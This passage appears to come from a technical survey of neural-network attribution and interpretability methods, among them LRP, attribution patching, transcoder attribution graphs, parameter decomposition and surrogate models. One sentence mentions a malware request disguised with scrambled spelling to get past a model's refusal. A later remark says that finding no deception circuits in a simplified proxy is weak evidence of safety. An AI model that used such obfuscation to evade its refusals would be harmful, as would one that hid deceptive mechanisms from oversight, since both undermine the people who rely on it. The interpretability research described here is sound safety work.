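| Method | Correlation, sentences | Deletion score, sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Deletion score, full reviews |
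|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On sentences, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, although it ignores the attention weights that AttnLRP was designed to include. Skipping softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They suggest this is partly because a gradient measured at the actual scores can miss the large effect of removing a word entirely.

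Leave-one-out is a questionable standard, though. Its deletion score on full reviews is less than half that of either LRP method. A long review may praise a film in several places, and removing any one of them would barely change the output, so leave-one-out can undervalue them all. In the example network, it overvalues parts 1 and 2 by assigning the full bonus to each. CP-LRP's lead on one test and AttnLRP's on another therefore don't show which method divides the relevance correctly.

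### Networks with random weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image networks by replacing the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they compared explanations of networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with explanations of networks trained on the correct labels.

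Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM takes the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that still has a map of the image. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its images stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and so did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by GradCAM's. The images looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

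With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with signs fell to zero. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. A black pixel with a value of 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradient is noise. A person who checks such a map by eye could easily accept one from a network that has learned nothing. LRP's basic rule has the same weakness in ReLU networks without biases, where it equals gradient times input.

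*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produces a different map when the network's weights are randomized. It also suggests that randomizing the weights makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map can therefore change simply because it has become noisier, so passing this test is weaker evidence in a method's favor.

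*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and an edge detector may both highlight it, and that similarity doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method. However, finding the right object is much easier than giving each pixel the right amount of credit, and for ordinary images nobody knows the correct amounts.

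## Attributing a prediction to components inside the network

A backward pass also scores hidden neurons on its way to the inputs, and sometimes a user needs those scores. For example, an engineer who wants an image classifier to stop relying on snow has to find the components that respond to snow. The components can be neurons, attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), convolutional filters (small grids of weights that scan an image for one pattern), or features that researchers extract from the network by further training.

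### Direct contributions to the score

In a transformer, part of this attribution is exact. The layers share one vector per word, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added and the numbers that first represented the word. The network then normalizes this vector and computes each logit as a weighted sum of its entries. With the normalization held fixed, the logit splits into one term per component:

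logit = (w · o₁)/s + (w · o₂)/s + … + (w · oₙ)/s + constant

Here oₖ is what component k added, w is the list of weights for that logit, and s is the number the normalization divides by. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit.

The terms add up exactly, but s depends on every component. Suppose three components contribute 6, 3 and −1 before the division and s is 2. The logit is 4, and the first component's direct contribution is 3. Removing that component would shorten the vector and so lower s. If s fell to 1.25, the logit would be 1.6, a drop of 2.4 instead of 3. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vector grows exponentially through the layers of many language models, and cites a conjecture that later layers use this growth to outweigh older information. A layer that does this weakens other components' terms by raising s, and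 its own direct contribution does not include that effect.

A larger omission is that direct contributions leave out indirect effects through later layers. An early attention head has a direct contribution of zero if the final weights use nothing it adds, but removing it may still change the prediction because later layers may depend on its output. Ameisen and colleagues ablated learned features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. Direct contributions predicted the change less well than a measure that also counted indirect paths.

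### Two connections into one unit

The example network has both kinds of effect. At 111, the hidden unit's direct contribution is 4. The connections from parts 1 and 2 into that unit have no direct contribution, because they reach the output only through it. To score them, one can cut them and see what happens:

| Connection from part 1 | Connection from part 2 | Output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
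| Kept | Kept | 7 | 6 |
| Cut | Kept | 3 | 4 |
| Kept | Cut | 3 | 4 |
| Cut | Cut | 3 | 2 |

Cutting either connection or both lowers the output by 4. Single cuts therefore give each connection a score of 4, which suggests that cutting both would lower the output by 8. The best linear fit to the four cases gives each connection a score of 2 and is off by 1 in every case. This is the same interaction as the one between parts 1 and 2. Looking inside the network shows where it happens but doesn't provide a way to divide it.

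### Scores fitted to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fit linear scores of this kind to networks with thousands of components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), resembles LIME with components in place of words or patches. It picks a random subset of components, sets their weights to zero, runs the network on an image and records the output. After many repetitions, it fits

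g(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

by ordinary least squares. The mask m has a 0 for each ablated component, and wᵢ is the attribution of component i. The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the network is right. One ablated network can process every test image, so the images can share the same ablations, and each image gets its own regression.

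| Network | Images | Components | Ablations | Share ablated each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 200,000 | 5% |

For new random subsets, the correlation between the outputs predicted from COAR's scores and the actual outputs averaged 0.74 on ResNet-18 and 0.65 on ResNet-50. On ResNet-18 it fell only to 0.68 when the test subsets contained 15% of the filters instead of 10%. COAR did better than four other methods on all three networks. The best of these on ResNet-50 was leave-one-out, with a correlation of 0.34. Another approximates leave-one-out from gradients. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt integrated gradients to hidden units and had low correlations throughout. COAR still did better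 than all four with between a half and a fifth as many ablations. The same procedure also gave predictive scores for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

A correlation of 0.65 means that the sum of the scores accounts for about 42% of the variation in the output. For leave-one-out, the share is about 12%.

Leave-one-out measures exactly what one filter adds to an intact network. COAR measures what a filter adds when many others are missing, and ablating 5% of ResNet-50 removes about 1,136 filters. A single interaction like the one in the example network can't explain the gap. If each connection into the hidden unit had a 5% chance of being absent, the linear fit would give both connections a score of about 3.8, close to leave-one-out's 4. The gap on ResNet-50 probably comes from the combined effect of removing many filters.

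The test also favours COAR, because the test's random ablations resemble those used to fit the scores. As with LIME's grey patches, setting weights to zero produces internal values that the network rarely or never saw in training. Shah and colleagues stress that ablating a component is not the same as removing it, and that their scores predict the network's response to this particular disturbance. They also obtained predictive scores with other ablation methods.

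### Editing a network with the scores

Editing the network tests whether the scores are useful for ablations chosen for a purpose. Shah and colleagues used a t-test to compare each component's scores on a few target images with its scores on reference images. They then ablated the components with the most extreme differences, without retraining.

| Goal of the edit | Components ablated | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
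|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |

Waterbirds and CelebA are photo datasets in which a misleading cue gives the right label for most images but fails for some groups. The edits needed only 20 training images from each group. Shah and colleagues had trained a network on data in which half of the airplane pictures contained the blue square, so adding the square to other pictures made the network misclassify them. Accuracy on ordinary images changed little in most of these tests, but the CelebA edit reduced overall test accuracy by about 5%.

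Another edit made CLIP less vulnerable to misleading words in an image. It raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on pictures with digitally added words, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written words. The photographs were not used to choose the components.

They also corrected individual mistakes. For example, ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. But each correction was a separate edit, so this did not produce a network without errors.

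An edit uses only the few highest or lowest scores out of thousands. A successful edit is good evidence that those components matter, but little evidence about the accuracy of the other scores. Shah and colleagues do not present ablation as the best way to edit a network.

### Estimating single ablations from a gradient

Researchers who study language models more often measure one component at a time. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as a swapped name. They copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component and every prompt.

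Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient of the output × change in the activation

The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate. In the example network, the hidden unit's weighted sum is 1 at input 111 and −1 at input 000. Copying the −1 into the run on 111 lowers the output by 4. The gradient at 111 is 4 and the change is −2, so the estimate is −8, twice the true effect. Copying the 1 into the run on 000 raises the output by 4, but the gradient there is 0, so the estimate is also 0.

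Both errors occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections in a language model. The R² was 0.27, and on average the estimates were about twice the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) found that components are missed when attention is saturated, meaning softmax has pushed the weights close to 0 or 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, or when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. It handles saturation by recomputing softmax exactly, and breaks up the cancellation by dropping random parts of the backward pass.

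Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Some earlier repairs had corrected for the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04. They therefore add the second-order term for the whole path:

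corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

M is the output, δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives of M. Computing the correction term takes one more backward pass. For large changes, the method splits δ into several steps and recomputes the gradient and the correction at each step.

A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink, so in the example network the extra term is zero and the first estimate stays at −8. Splitting the change into two steps gives the correct total of −4, because the gradient is 4 for the first step and 0 for the second, if the slope at the kink counts as 0. The language models in Zhang and Wang's tests have smoother activation functions, for which the extra term can help even without splitting the change.

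The next table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must pick the correct person out of two in a sentence. In the fact task, it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
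| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps remove most of the error on names for GPT-2 and Llama, but the error on facts stays at around half of the whole range. The subject matter may not be the only reason for this difference, because the fact prompts differed by a random word while the name prompts differed by a plausible swap. A single correction can also overshoot and make the estimate worse, as it does for Pythia.

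With an error of this size, researchers who examine only the top-ranked components can miss one that matters. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second-order term to the estimate to decide which heads to correct. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the heads above a threshold gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

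*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the pattern of the errors instead of second derivatives. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time on exact measurements of the components that looked most important. The paper reports gains on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

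Each component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so errors measured on some prompts can correct a component's average effect on others. For attention heads on a fact-completion task, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. It doesn't resolve the poor results for facts in the table, which concern individual prompts and other models. The measurements save more computation than they require only after a few thousand prompts.

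Even with perfect estimates of single effects, the separate effects of the two connections would still add up to twice their joint effect. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate single effects do not show that a group of components accounts for a behaviour.

### Replacing layers with readable features

The methods so far can identify an important neuron without explaining what it does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder is a layer trained to reproduce the output of a block of neurons from the same input. It has far more units than the block, but training keeps almost all of them at zero for any given word. These units, called features, are often easier to label than neurons. To label a feature, a person looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes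 more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the shared vector at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's neurons and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = W¹a¹ + W²a² + … + Wˡaˡ

Here xˡ is the shared vector at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature activations, and ŷˡ is the approximation of the neurons' output. In the second line, each pair of layers has its own weights W. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of ŷˡ plus a penalty for active features.

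Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each word or word fragment. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active, and its error was 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next word as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different. Errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

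A substitute that often disagrees with the original is a weak basis for explaining a particular prediction. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version that adds each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant and freezes the attention weights and the normalization. The local model then gives exactly the original's output, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because even a useless transcoder would match once its errors were added back.

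### Tracing one prompt

The local model makes it possible to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight includes every path through the frozen attention layers. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, apart from constants. This is the same exact sum as for the logit, but now every feature has one.

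To measure indirect effects, the method takes the absolute values of the edges and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies the scaled values along each path and adds the products. In the example network at 111, ignoring biases, the edges into the output have sizes 2, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 8. The hidden unit supplies half of this total, and parts 1 and 2 each supply half of the hidden unit's input. The influence of part 1 is therefore 2/8 + ½ × ½ = 0.5. Part 2 has an influence of 0.375 and part 3 has 0.125.

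Multiplied by 8, these influences are 4, 3 and 1. They match the Shapley values computed from a zero baseline, except that part 3's Shapley value is negative. The match again depends on the hidden unit's equal weights. In the second network from the section on passing the output back through the layers, the numbers would be 4.67, 2.33 and 1, like those from integrated gradients.

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They also merge features with similar roles by hand.

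One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the sum, and the two paths combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place while the approximate size stayed the same. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a final 2, so the experiments show the separation between the paths more clearly than the arithmetic within them.

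### What the graphs miss

Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing a path backward stops when it reaches one. For a prompt about telephone interviews, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the words. A more lenient score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from something other than error terms, was 0.80 and 0.78, respectively. These figures are for one prompt, and others can be much worse. When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

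Freezing attention causes another gap, the same one as in CP-LRP. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had picked 1945.

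Graphs normally leave out inactive features too. For some prompts, the explanation is that one feature kept another from becoming active, which a graph of active features can't show.

To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' influence scores. Part of this agreement is nearly automatic, so only the knock-on effects really test the graphs. With attention frozen, the immediate effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that define the edge between them.

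A stricter test compared how the local model and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the sizes of the changes. In the case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative values, not just zero, to change the output, and they typically reported the layer where the effect was largest. Those experiments support a broad account of which features promote which others, but they are weaker evidence for the value of any single edge.

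The cross-layer design can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. In one comparison, cross-layer paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. But if the original model does strengthen the signal in seven steps, the shorter graph describes a different computation.

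Another problem is that one concept may be split across many features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders reduced the reconstruction error but made these features even more specific.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weights models, and said the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps" behind an output. Training a transcoder can still take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

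*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues against replacing a layer with a transcoder. A transcoder computes a different kind of function from the layer, so its features do not correspond to particular weights in the model. This makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit, or to predict what the model will do on other kinds of text.

### Splitting the weights themselves

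Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, so that is where to look for them. The first method needed as much memory for each part as for the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts, each of which reads a single pattern from a layer's input and writes a single pattern to that layer's output.

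For every input, a small trained function gives each part an importance between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the parts so that the output stays the same. Removing a part with an importance of 0, partly or fully and together with any other unimportant parts, must therefore leave the output unchanged. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so that each input needs few parts.

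Testing combinations of ablations can reveal important components that single ablations miss. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂) is 1 if at least one of the two parts is present. When both are present, cutting either connection into the unit leaves the output at 1, so both would seem unimportant if tested separately. Cutting both lowers the output to 0, so at least one of them must be important.

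The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. Choosing numbers at random can miss combinations that damage the output, so the 2026 version, VPD, searches for the most damaging combinations and trains against them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work on real language models had covered only a single layer of GPT-2 small. VPD also splits attention layers, which transcoders for neurons do not split, and some of the parts span several attention heads. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the model's weights by hand and changed how it predicts emotions.

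In their comparison, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders did and split concepts less. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Weight-sparse transformers also explain a model through its own weights, but VPD works on a network already trained in the usual way. The comparison covers one small model, less than a hundredth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama used in the attribution patching tests.

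## Replacing the whole network with a simpler model

A global surrogate is a simpler model that copies the network's behaviour without using its components. To build one, a user runs the network on many inputs and trains a decision tree, a set of rules or a linear model to predict the network's outputs rather than the true outcomes.

A small tree copies the example network quite well when all eight masks are equally likely. It predicts 1 if part 1 is absent, 2.5 if part 1 is present without part 2, and 7.5 if both are present. With these three numbers, it captures 95% of the variation in the network's output, while the best additive model captures 86.7% with four. The tree does better because it can give part 2 a different effect when part 1 is present. But it leaves out part 3, which lowers the network's output by 1 whether or not the other parts are present.

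### Trees grown by querying the network

The classic tree method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. In an ordinary tree learner, every split divides the examples, so the lowest splits may depend on only a few of them. Before choosing a split deep in the tree, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point and uses the network to label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples.

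TREPAN grows the tree first where it can gain the most agreement. It gives each node n, or branching point, the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 20% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.02. One with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first. A split can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms". Growth stops at a node once the network almost always gives the same class there, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

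| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that the network can label an unlimited number of examples, while the heart-disease data covers only 303 patients. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits, compared with 155 for the ordinary tree.

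On promoters, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of examples and disagreed on 14.3%, a higher rate than the network's own 9.4% error. TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, so, like the marginal rule, it can produce combinations that never occur. Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem in the table by measuring agreement on real test examples, but the tree may still have used some of its splits on unrealistic inputs.

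### Rules chosen for agreement and simplicity together

TREPAN limits the size of its tree but does not weigh size against agreement. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) combines both in one objective. Its method, BETA, produces rules on two levels. An outer condition defines a group, such as smokers over 50, and inner rules give the network's answer within that group.

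BETA starts from a long list of candidate conditions and searches for the rules that maximize a weighted sum of five terms. Two terms reward agreeing with the network and covering as many people as possible. The other three reward using few conditions, avoiding rules that apply to the same person, and using different features in the outer conditions and the inner rules. Users limit the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best set exactly is too hard, so BETA uses a local search that is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because an empty set of rules already gets the maximum score on every term except coverage.

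In one test, BETA copied a five-layer network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. Using an average of 10 conditions per rule, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of people, while the other rule methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule for the same agreement. BETA also reached 85% with five groups, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models. These figures should be compared with those of the simplest possible copy, because if a network called 85% of people healthy, a single rule that called everyone healthy would agree with it just as often.

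Lakkaraju and colleagues then asked 33 people five questions each about the network's behaviour, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to get the label "healthy":

| Rules shown | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 368 seconds |
| BETA, built around the features in the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

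Another 11 people tested the version in the last row. In the example question, participants were told to answer from the rules in front of them, so the scores measure how well people read the rules, not how well they can predict the network, which disagrees with the rules on about 15% of cases.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

The insurance example in the first section used a linear copy. Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear copy the linearity score:

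λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here g is the linear model closest to the network f, and Var(f(x)) is the variance of the network's outputs. The example network scores 0.867 on masks.

A network can have a low linearity score without being complicated. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. It fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of the variation.

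A simpler model can score highly and still lose everything that made the network worth using. Suppose that the example network's formula gives the true outcome for each mask. The next table compares a network that has learned this outcome, a linear model trained on the outcome, and a linear copy of the network. All figures are R², and every column except the first measures accuracy.

| Case | Linearity score | Network | Linear model trained on outcomes | Linear copy |
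|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network learns the outcome exactly | 0.867 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Same, but part 1 has a weight of 10 instead of 2 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Network learns everything except the effect of part 3 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.833 |

In the top two rows, the copy is the same as the ordinary linear model. Both are wrong by 1 on every mask and the network is never wrong, so the copy misses all of the network's gain over the linear model. Raising the weight of part 1 lifts the score to 0.975 without reducing this error, because it only adds variation that any linear model can capture.

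In the bottom row, the network applies part 3's average effect in every case. It still performs better than the ordinary linear model because it includes the interaction. The copy performs worst because it lacks the interaction and has the same error about part 3 as the network. The three models ranked in the same order on the insurance data.

Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices shows that a single score may not hold for every group. The score fell from about 0.65 in the training range to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. He attributes the drop to highly non-linear behaviour there. Part of the drop could also come from the formula. It divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so a small mismatch gives a low score in a group whose predictions are all similar. The score did not fall in the richest tenth, although the network's typical error was higher there (0.93, compared with 0.52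 in the training range).

A simpler model sometimes predicts as well as the network. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained four kinds of model on data from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write a formula for each model using only the model's predictions. Across 32 models, the formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms. An additive formula with 42 terms, fitted by ordinary least squares, reached 0.959. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, with R² values of 0.941 and 0.925. On later patients, the networks had AUCs of 0.791 and 0.789 for the two outcomes, while logistic regression had 0.794 for both. A hospital with these results could use the logistic regression instead of having to explain a network.

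Liu and Yang also checked whether people can learn anything about patients from faithful copies. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified copies that stay much closer to the original network than a tree does. They trained small transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified only the attention step in the second layer.

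The main simplification kept only the few directions in which the layer's queries and keys varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original model's almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at nesting levels 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

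Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another version, each position attended only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper strings. Someone who studied it instead would overestimate how well the original performs on deeply nested strings.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced models keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even level, and lose finer features that matter only on harder strings. A simpler model of the example network can fail in the same way. If parts 1 and 2 always occur together in the data, the model 1 + 7z₁ − z₃ matches the network exactly on that data, but on the new mask 100 it gives 8, while the network gives 3.

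They repeated the test on models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All these models were small, and each test simplified only one component. Fitting the simplification on more varied data might narrow the gaps.

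*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a later paper that reports a similar loss of faithfulness and a possible fix. An explainer trained on a toy network's familiar activations became steadily less faithful as the inputs shifted, and adapting it removed nearly all of the loss.

Other results are more encouraging about using familiar data to predict behavior on new data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models on bracket strings and found that their internal representations of familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow on new ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used five tasks to compare ways of predicting whether a language model would be right. Internal features that causally affected the output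 were more reliable predictors than other features, especially on shifted data. Both papers examined the original models, so their results do not show that a simplified copy would have kept the information needed for these predictions.

The same concern applies to the replacement models described in the previous section, which are built from learned features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a proxy may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. It also asks whether a model is safe if researchers find no circuits for deception in its proxy. The bracket experiments suggest that finding none would be poor evidence of safety, because the simplified models had lost features that mattered mainly on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations on controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate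 it.

### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Auditors often can't inspect the internals of the language model they want to explain, so they study an open model instead. This surrogate hasn't been trained to copy the target. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such surrogates match their targets, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

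For a yes/no question, they recorded the log-odds, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Their attributions were leave-one-out scores for single sentences or words. Both measurements need only the probabilities that some companies provide with a model's answers. For open models, they also compared attention patterns and the way each removal changed the model's last internal vector. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models, where 1 is perfect:

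| Test | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Direction of internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions), sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.201 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.019 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.016 |
| ANLI, first round (does one text imply another) | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.093 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.094 |

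The BoolQ and WinoGrande figures are squared correlations. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and use a related score, so their figures are comparable only within a row.

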